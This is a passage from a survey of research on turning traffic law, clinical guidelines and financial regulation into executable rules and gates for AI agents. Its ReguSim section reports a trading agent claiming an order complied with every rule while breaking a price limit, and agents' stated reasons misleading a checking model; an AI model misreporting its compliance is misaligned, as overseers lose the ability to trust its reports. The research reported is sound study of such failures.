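    separated_by_line(Own, Line, Next), solid_white(Line),
    do_by(overtake(Car, Other), use_lane(Car, Next)).
```

The last condition limits the ban to overtaking by way of the oncoming lane. All of these predicates still need to be grounded in data. A map could supply the lanes and their markings, the sensors could detect the other vehicle, and the car's planning software can supply the intended lane. If snow hides the line and the map doesn't show it, Prolog cannot derive `solid_white(Line)`, so the rule does not prohibit the manoeuvre. The program also needs data on what the line separates, because another rule lets drivers cross a solid white line that marks the edge of the carriageway.

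The four-stage prompt translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly, compared with 12 for direct translation from ordinary English and 11 for translation from a more regular form of English, close to logic. Both alternatives were given 19 worked examples, while the four-stage prompt had none. But its lead over direct translation could be due to chance. Only one of the two methods was right on each of five rules, and the four-stage prompt was right on four of them. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in eight. All three methods translated the overtaking rule above correctly, so that example doesn't show that the four stages are needed.

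Every method failed on the same three rules. One forbids a driver to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, and the translations lost the connection between the narrow lane and the ban. The other two do not instruct drivers. One states that crossing the line does not break the separate rule on overtaking, and the other states that a pedestrian may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane.

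A correct translation may also be unusable. The model turned "safe" distances into a predicate called `safe_distance` without giving a number, so an engineer would still have to make the choices that Maierhofer and colleagues made. It also tended to translate "Stop until the light turns green" as a fixed prohibition, because ordinary Prolog has no operators for time. Current models are far ahead of GPT-4.1 and might score higher on the translation, but they would still lack a number for the safe distance because the law doesn't give one.

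### Finding the provisions that apply

In these studies, people had already chosen which rules to translate. A vehicle that must obey a whole traffic code also has to work out which provisions apply where it is. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated this as a separate problem in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*. They split four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, and built a tree of 227 scenario tags for road types, markings, signals, weather, road users and so on. A language model labels each pair of provision and tag yes or no, depending on whether the provision describes a scenario with that feature. All the methods they compared used Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

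| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Fine-tuning on labelled provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Looking up relevant reference text | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Learned anchors | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

With plain prompting, the model found nearly all the correct tags, but about four in five of the tags it assigned were wrong. Jian and colleagues think it relied on which features usually occur together on real roads. When a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added "intersection" and "crosswalk", though the provision required neither.

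These extra tags matter because the system retrieves a provision only if the current scene has all of the provision's tags. If a traffic-light rule is wrongly tagged "crosswalk", the system won't retrieve it at a light without a crosswalk. A missing tag has the opposite effect, making the system retrieve the rule in too many scenes. Low tagging precision can therefore make a car ignore laws that apply to it, and the high recall of plain prompting doesn't prevent this.

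An anchor is a sequence of learned values, 20 tokens long, that the system adds to the prompt for one tag. Training adjusts only the anchors, not the model. Written definitions for each tag did nearly as well as separate anchors, with an F1 of 0.764, while a single anchor shared by all the tags scored 0.260. So most of the gain seems to come from telling the model what each tag means. Training also needed provisions that people had already labelled, so another country's traffic code would probably require new labels.

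### From provisions to driving requirements

Jian and colleagues then had the model turn the retrieved provisions into lists of things a car must do and must not do. They reduced 5,897 recorded scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of tags and compared the model's lists with human-written ones. Measured by overlap of single words, the model's lists scored an F1 of 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, compared with 0.364 and 0.390 for the best alternative methods.

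Shared words are weak evidence that a requirement is legally correct. Suppose the correct prohibition is "do not overtake when the vehicle ahead signals left". If the model writes "right" instead of "left", eight of the nine words still match, for a score of 0.89, although the car would obey the wrong rule. A correct paraphrase, "passing is forbidden while the car in front indicates left", scores about 0.21. Jian and colleagues also compared word pairs and used a measure of similarity in meaning. The meaning-based measure is fairer to paraphrases, but sentences about turning left and turning right are also similar in meaning. A better test would apply the model's rule and the correct one to the same traffic situations and count how often the results differ.

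The group also installed its system as a monitor in 20 automated vehicles from research institutions at a national competition in China. The vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic. 85% of them made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as changing lanes over a solid white line. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crossings. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so the figures are not estimates of how often such cars break the law in ordinary traffic. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. This is better evidence than the word scores, but it is more informative about false alarms than about violations the monitor missed.

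### When obeying one rule means breaking another

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a lane beside a solid white line. If the ban on crossing the line is absolute, an automated car has to wait until somebody moves the lorry. One of the German court rules permits crossing in "exceptional cases" but doesn't list them.

Rulebooks are one answer to this problem. In the survey by Manas and colleagues, a rulebook is a ranking of rules by importance, which lets a vehicle break a less important rule to satisfy a more important one. Crossing a line to avoid an obstacle is one of their examples. With the lorry, the car might compare three plans:

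| Plan | Causes a collision | Blocks traffic | Crosses the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | no | yes | no |
| Cross when the oncoming lane is clear | no | no | yes |
| Cross in front of an oncoming van | yes | no | yes |

If the columns are in order from the most important rule to the least, the program first rules out colliding and then rules out waiting, so it crosses when the way is clear. Swapping the last two columns makes it wait instead.

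A ranking alone can't handle every such case. Another of the court rules forbids crossing the line to pass a vehicle that has stopped to turn left and is waiting for oncoming traffic. The ranking that makes the car pass the lorry would also make it pass the turning vehicle. To distinguish them, engineers would need another predicate for whether the vehicle ahead will soon move, and the car would have to judge this from clues such as that vehicle's indicator or hazard lights.

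Someone also has to rank the rules, and the law doesn't always do so. In Germany, traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others merge in turn. Esterle and colleagues consider these rules contradictory because the code does not make merging an exception to right of way. After a collision, courts often divide the blame. In other cases, the courts do rank the rules. They forbid a vehicle's load to project over the centre line unless this avoids endangering traffic on the right and doesn't endanger oncoming traffic.

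Automatic translation has not solved this part of the problem. Zin and colleagues' translations captured many exceptions that began with "unless" but did not consistently state which of two conflicting rules prevails. Jian and colleagues leave justified departures from the rules to future work.

### What authorities do when a driverless car breaks the law

California's Assembly Bill 1777 lets police issue traffic citations to a driverless vehicle's manufacturer and sets rules on emergency geofencing, which keeps vehicles out of a given area (Asperin, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, June 2026). Another California rule penalises a robotaxi company if its vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). Elsewhere, *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, September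 2026) describes police and states as still working out how to punish the companies. The US Department of Transportation has urged developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*).

Regulators can also restrict a whole fleet. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the decision. Three Waymo cars entered a stretch of Highway 101 closed for construction, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo pointed out that the construction incident caused no injuries or collisions, but the department cited repeated intrusions into work zones despite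 earlier corrective measures.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. It had already halted them in California once in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The California ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. This kind of penalty suits a fleet better than a ticket does, because cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake.

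The 30-minute limit would be fairly easy to turn into a constraint, using a clock and a predicate for blocking an emergency vehicle. The freeway incidents are harder because road crews can close a lane with cones before any map shows the closure, and patrol cars may hold back traffic by the way they drive. A formal rule against entering a closed road has no effect until the car recognises that the road is closed.

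## Clinical guidelines and medical agents

Many clinical guidelines are already written a little like programs. They recommend a scan or a drug if the patient has certain symptoms or test results, and they often give the numbers that traffic law leaves out. The facts about the patient are harder to get because they are scattered through notes that doctors wrote for other doctors, and a system has to find them before it can apply any rule.

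### Arden Syntax, GLIF and PROforma

Attempts to turn medical guidance into software began in the early 1980s, according to *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* Several specialised languages followed. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* explains that Arden Syntax divides medical knowledge into modules that each encode one decision, while GLIF and PROforma describe networks of decisions and actions that unfold over time.

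People had to encode every guideline by hand, often more than once. An Arden module defines its patient data locally, so a hospital with a different database must rewrite those definitions. *Retrospective checking of compliance with practice guidelines for acute stroke care* calls this the "curly braces problem", an early failure of grounding. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reports that later software could generate the database queries that connect a GLIF guideline to a hospital's records. Even so, the languages were used very little in practice. *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* attributes this mainly to the gap between guidelines and patient data, and partly to the number of guidelines. In November 2015, one clearinghouse listed 486 guidelines for hypertension alone.

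Today's standard is Clinical Quality Language, which works with several common formats for patient data. But experts still have to translate the guideline prose by hand, as Xie and Du (2026) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*.

### Converting a NICE guideline

*Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.5 to translate guidance on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into an executable model. The guidance comes from NICE, which publishes clinical guidelines for England and Wales.

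One recommendation concerns people aged 60 and over who have lost weight and have at least one of seven other problems, such as back pain or newly diagnosed diabetes. Doctors should consider an urgent CT scan for them. The model converts this in three steps:

1. It lists the medical terms, or constants, and sorts them into categories. "CT" is a type of imaging, "back pain" is a symptom, and "urgent" goes under general findings.
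2. It defines predicates that connect the categories, such as `have(symptom)` and `consider(imaging, finding)`.
3. It writes the rule as an answer set program, using only those constants and predicates.

With five of the seven problems left out, the result is:

```
consider("CT", "urgent") :-
    age(X), X >= 60, have("weight loss"),
    1 { have("back pain"); have("new-onset diabetes"); ... } 7.
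```

The numbers around the braces mean "at least one and at most seven of these".

A fourth step applies the rules to a patient. For example, the model reads a description of a 63-year-old with weight loss and back pain, and writes `age(63)`, `have("weight loss")` and `have("back pain")`. A conventional solver combines these facts with the rules and derives `consider("CT", "urgent")`. A doctor can trace that conclusion to the rule that produced it.

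The researchers' prompt contained six worked examples. One was this same recommendation, but it mistakenly used `X>60`, which leaves out people who are exactly 60, a boundary mistake like the one in AWS's refund example. The model still wrote `X>=60`. All six examples came from the pancreatic guidance, so the prompt included answers to some of the rules in that part of the test. The lung cancer results are a better measure of how the model handles new text.

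### What the clinicians found

The method produced 40 pancreatic rules and 56 lung rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with its source and classified it as correct, incorrect, missing key information, containing invented content, or not translated. Most of the pancreatic rules were correct. On average, 54.8% of the lung cancer rules were correct, compared with 58.2% for a simpler prompt that wrote the rules in one step, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stepwise method did leave fewer recommendations untranslated.

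Missing information was the most common error. Sometimes the model wrote that a patient needs surveillance but not for which disease, and sometimes it dropped a word such as "urgent". In the NICE guidance, an urgent CT scan means one done within two weeks. Without that word, a routine scan several months later would satisfy the rule, and a cancer could spread in the meantime. An agent that places orders itself could book the later scan and pass every check. Agents place orders this way in MedAgentBench, a simulated medical-records system. Gupta and colleagues define this category of error as incomplete "but still clinically effective", which is hard to accept when the missing word is "urgent".

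The model rarely invented content. Its only invention for the pancreatic guideline was to specify a "pancreatic protocol CT" where the guideline has an ordinary CT. Some recommendations, such as one that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain kind of scan, produced no rule because they aren't about individual patients. The model also handled sequence poorly. One recommendation was to offer a CT scan before draining the bile duct, but the model never represented the draining as a separate action, so the program could not enforce the order.

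To test the whole process, the researchers ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. The program's recommendations had a precision of 89.4%, a recall of 76.6% and an F1 of 82.5%. It missed nearly a quarter of the recommendations that should have applied, but seven of the 18 misses involved the same recommendation, so a single correction might recover many of them. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest remain untested in use.

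Most of these errors came from missing or superfluous patient facts rather than the rules. Missing facts are especially problematic because `not` treats an unrecorded fact as false in these programs. One rule for people with pancreatic abnormalities includes the condition `not have("jaundice")`, so it also applies when nobody recorded whether the patient was jaundiced. The language's stricter negation could prevent this, but only if the model extracted from the notes whether anybody had checked for jaundice.

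### Correct rules and wrong facts

A wrong recommendation can come from a bad rule or a misread record. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide the work so that these two sources of error can be studied separately. In their system, MedDEx, a language model reads the record and fills in a fixed list of conditions, such as whether surgeons have already removed the tumour. Ordinary code then follows the guideline's decision tree to narrow the treatment options, and the model writes a plan within those that remain. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the code, and the researchers reviewed it. The models that read the records were much smaller, with seven or eight billion parameters.

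The table compares MedDEx with the best competing method on each measure, using Qwen3-8B throughout.

| | Best other method | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP, agreement with the right conclusion | 83.71% | 96.29% |
| MEGA-CDP, similarity to the right path | 77.60% | 80.74% |
| MedGUIDE, multiple-choice accuracy | 69.36% | 69.70% |
| Exact lung cancer stage, English records | 18.3% | 31.9% |
| Exact lung cancer stage, Chinese records | 22.1% | 30.3% |

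In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built MEGA-CDP by having GPT-5.2 convert guidelines into decision trees and then write a fictional patient for each route through a tree. MedDEx takes its rules from the same trees, so they were correct almost by definition. The 96.29% in the first row therefore mostly measures how well one model recovered facts that another had written into the case. The 12.6-point lead is still informative, because the competing methods had the same guideline knowledge but applied it less reliably.

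MedDEx gained little on MedGUIDE because the rules often left the model to choose among several acceptable options. With the rules, MedDEx still needed only two model calls per case on MedGUIDE, compared with 20.7 for MedAgents, the closest competitor, in which several simulated specialists discuss the patient.

The staging results come from real patient records. Doctors stage lung cancer by the tumour itself (T), the lymph nodes (N) and spread to distant sites (M), and MedDEx applies standard rules to the extracted facts to compute all three. It more than doubled the accuracy of most competitors but still got the full stage wrong about 70% of the time. Errors compound here too. With Qwen2.5-7B on English records, T was right in 52.5% of cases, N in 70.8% and M in 67.4%. All three were right in 26.9% of cases, close to the 25% expected if the errors were independent.

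In one case, a surgeon had removed a 1.8 cm tumour, and one of two lymph nodes near the lung contained cancer. MedDEx recorded the cancerous node and chose the treatment path for patients who have had surgery. LCAgent, another system that uses rules to choose the path, missed the node and gave the wrong cancer stage.

Lu and colleagues also found that the same rules performed worse when given poorer facts. With MedDEx's full set of extraction steps, the rules' output matched the treatment scenario chosen by the patient's own clinician in 67.0% of cases. Agreement fell to 24.7% when the rules received only a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage. In another test, the rules and the model received identical facts, including the correct stage. The rules matched the clinician in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for the best prompt. Adding step-by-step reasoning and worked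 examples to the prompt did not close the gap.

### Larger models and missing information

A larger model might read records better and also apply the guideline without any code. Chen and colleagues gave some larger models the guideline text and tested them on MEGA-CDP. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision in 75.4% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 63.1%, only slightly above the 60.9% for Qwen3-8B. These scores can't be compared with MedDEx's 96.29% because the two groups graded answers differently; under Lu and colleagues' grading, Qwen3-8B alone scored 83.2%. Both larger models now have stronger successors, and neither study shows whether rules would still help those.

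The models did much worse when they had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, as a medical agent often would. Claude's accuracy fell to 45.4% and GPT-5.4's to 23.7%. GPT-5.4 failed to complete about a quarter of the conversations in the required format, which explains part of its drop and has little to do with medicine.

Chen and colleagues also measured whether the models followed the guideline's steps. An LLM judge gives each pair of steps a score *c* between 0 and 1 for how well the model's step matches the guideline's. A program then aligns the two sequences in order and computes

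cost = (1/K) Σ (1 − c)

over the *K* aligned pairs, so a perfect match costs zero. With the full case description, GPT-5.4 had the lowest cost, 28.4%. Qwen3-235B had the most correct answers, 75.8%, but a cost of 41.2%. A model can evidently reach the right decision by the wrong route. That may do no harm to the patient in question, but an agent that skips a kidney test and happens to choose a safe drug could skip the same test for someone whose kidneys are failing.

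### Asking the model at every branch

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the decision to the model. It also converts a guideline into a tree, which people then check, but at each branch it asks GPT-4o a yes-or-no question about the patient, such as whether they have a sudden, severe "thunderclap" headache. Code counts the answers where the guideline requires, for example, two of three features, and moves to the next branch. The system logs every question and answer, but one mistaken "yes" near the top can end the process before it reaches the right branch.

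The researchers tested the system on 323 fictional patients with headache, back pain or possible prostate cancer. It missed nobody who needed a referral, but all 99 back-pain cases and 91 of the 96 prostate cases counted as referrals, so a program that referred everyone would have done nearly as well on those two conditions. The headache cases are a better test because 30 of the 128 patients needed no referral. The reported precision of 0.82 implies that the system referred 21 or 22 of those 30. It often misread statements such as "denies neurological deficits".

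Choosing the correct pathway was harder than deciding whether to refer. The F1 score was 0.44 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer, where many branches depend on a blood-test threshold. Back pain was difficult partly because the guideline distinguishes a first episode from pain that has not improved after one to six weeks, and the model sometimes mixed up these time periods.

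### Training the guideline into the model

Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations from 841 US guideline documents and turned them into 2,793 small programs. They used these programs to write and mark practice questions. Some questions ask what the guideline recommends for a patient. Others change one fact and ask how the answer changes, as when a patient's kidney function falls below the cut-off for a drug. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the questions and rewarded it when its answers matched the programs' output. The trained model, MedGuideX, does not run the programs when it is given a patient's case.

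MedGuideX raised average accuracy across four medical benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.8%. Training on the guidelines' raw text lowered accuracy to 48.5%, so converting the text into programs seems to have helped. CPGPrompt scored 40.2% with the same base model, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because it is designed to follow a guideline's referral pathways, while the benchmarks consist of exam questions and diagnoses. The benchmarks also do not measure how often MedGuideX follows a guideline.

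This method would also take away some of a hospital's control over how a particular guideline is enforced. If NICE changes an age limit from 60 to 55, an engineer can edit one line of a rule and test it. With a trained model, the engineer has to retrain it or add the change to its prompt, and can't check that the old limit is gone by reading the code. Training and rules can work together, though, and a model trained this way might be better at extracting the facts that a separate rule program needs.

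### Patients with several conditions

Specialist societies usually write guidelines for one disease at a time, but many patients have several. Xie and Du looked for conflicts in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that doctors also use for heart and kidney disease. Language models translated the recommendations into rules, and an SMT solver compared them in pairs. Two rules conflict if they give opposing advice on the same drug and the solver finds that a patient could meet both sets of conditions.

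| Relationship between the conditions | Conflicting pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They overlap | 2,442 | Give the drug for diabetes with kidney disease; withhold it when low blood pressure causes symptoms |
| One includes the other | 115 | Avoid metformin below one level of kidney function; never use it below a lower level |
| They are identical | 37 | Continue the drug in patients on dialysis; stop it in patients on dialysis |

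The first row makes up 94% of the total, although the paper's abstract gives 90.6%. The row counts pairs of rules, not patients. One warning about low blood pressure can clash with dozens of recommendations, so the number of separate medical problems is probably much smaller. Many of these conflicts have an obvious answer, because doctors normally put a warning against a drug ahead of a general recommendation to use it. Cedar's fixed priority of `forbid` over `permit` would do the same. It would also settle the dialysis conflict by stopping the drug every time, but the guidelines disagree about whether that is right, so a clinician has to decide before anyone encodes the rule.

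The solver used rules that people had corrected. Before the corrections, 80.1% of 565 rules matched their source exactly. In 63 of the 111 faulty rules, the model had lost context such as a section heading. For example, a recommendation under "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) might not repeat the diagnosis, so the extracted rule also applied to patients without diabetes. The HIPAA rules had similar errors when a definition was in another section.

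Without human corrections, the whole system detected conflicts with an F1 of 0.861. GPT-5 scored 0.298 and found fewer than one in five of the conflicts. The test somewhat favours the system, because Xie and Du drew the test pairs from the system's own output before experts checked them. Conflicts that the system had initially missed were therefore unlikely to be in the test.

### Departing from a guideline on purpose

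A good doctor sometimes decides not to follow a guideline, such as when the patient refuses a scan or is too frail for any treatment that could follow from it. NICE's CT recommendation allows this discretion because it requires doctors only to consider the scan. Extracting rules from a guideline can remove that discretion. Nine of the faulty rules that Xie and Du found had changed the strength or direction of the advice, for example by turning "should be considered" into a firm recommendation.

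The benchmarks are also poor at recognising justified departures from guidelines. MEGA-CDP accepts only the guideline's own conclusion. The lung cancer benchmark used for MedDEx compares each treatment plan with what the patient's clinician wrote, so a system loses marks for following the guideline when the clinician departed from it, whether for good reason or by mistake. Deng and colleagues found that cases requiring clinical judgement were consistently difficult for CPGPrompt. They think this difficulty may be inherent in guideline-based systems and recommend keeping people involved.

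A gate can leave room for judgement by accepting a recorded reason in place of the scan:

```
block close_case(patient)
   if urgent_ct_rule_applies(patient)
      and not urgent_ct_requested(patient)
      and not clinician_reason_recorded(patient)
```

As with refund approvals, the reason has to come from a source the agent cannot write to. The gate can confirm that a clinician entered a reason, but another clinician would have to judge whether it was good enough.

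## Financial regulation and trading or payment agents

Financial rules contain many limits, deadlines and thresholds, and banks already hold most of the relevant facts in databases, so these rules ought to be fairly easy to turn into code. The most thorough official attempt was Digital Regulatory Reporting, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England ran with large banks in 2018 and 2019. It dealt with the reports that firms send to regulators, not with AI agents, but an agent that approves mortgages would need the same rules in the same form.

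### Two limits in JavaScript

The first pilot ran from June to December 2018 with Barclays, Credit Suisse, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest and Santander, according to the FCA's *Previous DRR Phases*. The team encoded two rules as they stood at the time. One allowed no more than 15% of a lender's mortgages to exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income. The other required a bank's core capital to be "at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets at all times", with riskier assets counting for more.

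In the prototype described in the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report*, subject experts and engineers wrote the two checks in JavaScript. The regulator's computer sent the code to the banks' computers over a distributed ledger, a database shared between organisations. The code ran there on synthetic data, and the regulator received the result of each check, but the underlying data stayed with the bank.

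Each check is short, but a gate on a lending agent would need more than the formula. A loan of five times income breaks no rule by itself, because the limit applies to the lender's mortgages as a group. If the lender measures the share over a quarter, a gate that tested the 15% limit after every loan would refuse any large loan among the first six, since even one in six is 16.7%. The capital rule applies "at all times", so a check before each loan would match its wording better.

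### Ambiguity, data and cost

The pilot team found that even reporting instructions meant to be unambiguous needed rewording before anyone could convert them efficiently. Otherwise, programmers had to fill gaps with their own assumptions. The instructions for one report were often spread across several legal documents.

The team sorted problems with definitions into four kinds. A definition can cover too much, cover too little, depend on undefined terms, or be clear but require information that the firm doesn't have. A definition of "declared income" could have all four problems. A lender might wrongly count a one-off bonus, leave out a second job, disagree with other lenders about what "regular" overtime is, or have no record of which part of a salary was overtime.

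None of the conversion methods had been shown to scale. Writing the code by hand was expensive, though a single shared translation, as in rules as code, would cut the cost. The team also drafted a restricted language that lawyers might be able to read and generated code from it, but ran out of time to use that code in the prototype. The pilot did not settle who would be liable for errors in a shared translation.

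The second phase, which HSBC joined in 2019, looked at whether the idea was worth paying for. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment* estimates that a large lender spent £1.15 million a year on staff for mortgage reporting. About 15% of this went on interpreting the rules, and about two thirds on preparing data and producing the reports. Official code could save some of that production work, but only if firms described their data in the same way. In six weeks the team built a data model that reduced the definitions in ten mortgage reports from 860 to 160, though nobody had yet validated it or used it for a real report.

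Accounting reports looked harder, partly because a central program cannot reproduce the adjustments that accountants make to some totals by hand. The team found no existing product that met all its requirements and thought the business case for mortgage reporting alone was weak. It still recommended more investment because the case improved when several kinds of report shared the cost.

### What became of the programme

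The regulators then commissioned an independent review from PA Consulting. According to the FCA's summary, the review recommended that they keep monitoring tools for writing executable rules before committing to one, and work next on a dictionary of the terms in their rulebooks. By then the FCA and the Bank of England were pursuing the work separately. They began a joint programme in July 2021, and the Bank's *Transforming data collection* lists "potentially rewriting our instructions as code" among its possible steps.

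Parts of that programme became a new project, Future Banking Data, in 2025. Its first result was the deletion of 37 reporting templates, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA PS27/26* (2025). The PRA, the Bank's supervisory arm, proposes "pragmatic and incremental changes" to bank reporting in its discussion paper *DP1/26* (2026). Deleting templates leaves less to encode, but these changes are far from the original plan for a rulebook that computers could run.

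The idea has gone further in derivatives. A committee at ISDA, the industry's trade association, agrees on one interpretation of each set of reporting rules and publishes it as open code. By November 2025 the code covered rules in the US, the EU, the UK, Japan and four other jurisdictions. ISDA (2025) reports that four firms were using it, 15 were testing it, and a full installation took 12 to 21 months. The databases that collect these reports accepted 98.2% of submissions under the EU rules and 100% under Singapore's. These rates show that the reports passed the databases' checks, but they are weaker evidence that the committee interpreted the law correctly.

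Derivatives had an advantage over mortgages because the industry already shared a data standard. PA Consulting's *Digital Regulatory Reporting* (2023), which compares five international projects, also concludes that a common data model has to come first. In South Africa, the company that will collect derivatives reports plans to publish the rules as code before reporting starts, according to ISDA's *DRR InfoHub* (2023). Mondo Visione's *ISDA Animation* (2026) describes AI agents that ISDA is developing to convert rule changes into code.

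### From a Taiwanese statute to a solver

Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, had a language model do the translation. Their system reads a penalty decision by Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission, finds the relevant statutes, and writes both the law and the facts as constraints for the solver Z3. One decision concerned an insurer with too little capital. The Insurance Act sorts insurers into four levels and requires stronger remedies at each. In simplified form, the constraints are:

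```
ratio = own_capital / risk_capital × 100

level = 4 if ratio < 50 or net_worth < 0
        3 if 50 ≤ ratio < 150
        2 if 150 ≤ ratio < 200
        1 if ratio ≥ 200

level_2_done = plan_submitted and plan_executed
level_3_done = level_2_done and person_removed
                            and asset_approved

penalty if (level = 3 and not level_3_done)
        or (level = 2 and not level_2_done)
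        or (level = 4 and not level_4_done)
```

The insurer's ratio was 111.09, which put it at level 3. It had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out. The system uses Z3 to check whether the law, these facts and the statement "there is no penalty" can all be true together. They can't, which confirms the violation.

To find a remedy, the system keeps the law fixed and lets the solver change facts at a price. It minimises

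Σ *wᵢλᵢ*

where *λᵢ* is 1 if the solver changes fact *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *wᵢ* is the cost of the change, normally 1. For the insurer, the answer was a single change: `plan_executed` goes from false to true.

That answer is incomplete because level 3 also requires `person_removed` and `asset_approved`, which the decision didn't mention. The system leaves unmentioned facts open, so the solver can assume both are true without counting them as changes. An insurer that carried out only that plan might still face a penalty. The system also gives every changed fact equal weight, however hard it is to change. Under the published formula, raising `own_capital` from 111.09 to 200 would move the insurer to level 1 and would also count as one change, even though it requires 80% more capital. Hsia and colleagues allow for different weights, but someone would have to choose them.

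The researchers tested the system on 87 penalty decisions, with a database of 75 laws and 3,753 provisions. Cases averaged about 13 variables and 31 constraints. Human reviewers accepted the model's first version of the code in 75 of the 87 cases (86.2%). Common errors were leaving out affected clients, failing to set the fine to zero when necessary, and writing constraints that contradicted each other.

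All 87 cases ended in a penalty, so if the solver finds no violation, the system revises the constraints until the solver finds one. This catches rules that are too lenient but can miss rules that are too strict. A fairer test would include firms that the regulator had investigated and cleared.

In another test, the system had to find a change that would avoid the penalty, or recognise that none existed. It scored 100%, but this was guaranteed because the solver's own answers defined what was correct. The 33.3% scored by a language model alone is more informative. The model wrongly declared 50 of the 63 solvable cases impossible.

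### Stated reasons and submitted orders

A trading agent can describe a rule correctly and break it in the same reply. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market and records each agent's explanation separately from its order. A program checks the order against the rules and the agent's holdings. Each agent starts with $100,000 and makes three decisions a day for ten days. The simulation moves the price sharply on two of those days to test limits on daily price changes.

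In a setting modelled on mainland China's stock market, DeepSeek V4 Pro held 900 shares when the price rose from $102.30 to $118.10. It noted that the 15.4% rise was "far exceeding the 10% daily band", but proposed to sell all 900 shares and claimed that the order complied with every rule. The gate rejected the order because the highest permitted price was $112.53. It also found that the order broke a rule against reselling shares on the day they were bought, because the agent had bought 100 of the 900 that day. The prompt did not include the number of shares bought that day, so only the first error was clearly the model's.

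Newer models also submitted forbidden orders. The program rejected an average of 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Astra's low rate partly reflects inactivity, because the averages count a session without orders as zero rejections and Astra placed no orders in 42.5% of its sessions. Rejection rates were higher when models were prompted to be aggressive than when they were prompted to be conservative (14.6% versus 3.2% for Astra).

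Explanations can also mislead a second model that checks the orders. Claude Fable wrongly approved 6.25% of forbidden orders when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. When it also saw the trader's reasons, this rose to 14.84%. An instruction to check each figure against the account lowered it to 1.56%. The effect was clear only for Claude Fable, but the price limit and the resale rule need no model at all:

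|price / previous close − 1| ≤ 0.10

shares sold ≤ shares held − shares bought today

A gate can evaluate both from the price and the account record before the order reaches the market.

### Manipulation across many orders

Market manipulation is harder to check because each order in a scheme may be lawful by itself. US law on futures trading defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A program checking a large order when it is submitted has no cancellation to observe, and the trader may later cancel only because the price moved. The program has to infer intent from a pattern of orders, and sometimes from messages or instructions outside the trading record. The UK's civil rules on market abuse do not always require proof of intent, but they let a trader defend some orders by showing a legitimate reason, which is no easier for a program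 to judge.

Luo and colleagues tested whether models can recognise such patterns. Their benchmark, ReguBench, contains 900 marked trades from 225 artificial scenarios, half of them manipulative. The model sees each marked trade with up to four records on either side and must decide whether that trade belongs to a scheme. The table compares four language models with logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

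| Pattern | What happens | F1, language models | F1, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash trading | One party buys and sells similar amounts | 66.7–73.4% | 81.3% |
| Spoofing | A trader places large orders and cancels them | 74.9–83.5% | 100% |
| Pump and dump | Heavy buying raises the price, then the buyers sell | 36.6–71.4% | 76.8% |
| Churning | Repeated trades leave holdings almost unchanged | 65.2–80.0% | 88.0% |
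| Marking the close | Large trades cluster near the end of a period | 52.5–70.5% | 100% |

These scores come from records with neutral account names. When the names hinted at each trader's role, F1 was higher by 8.0 points for GPT-6 Astra, 10.1 for Kimi K3, 13.5 for Claude Fable and 18.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A real manipulator is unlikely to choose a revealing account name, so the lower scores are the better guide to performance on real cases.

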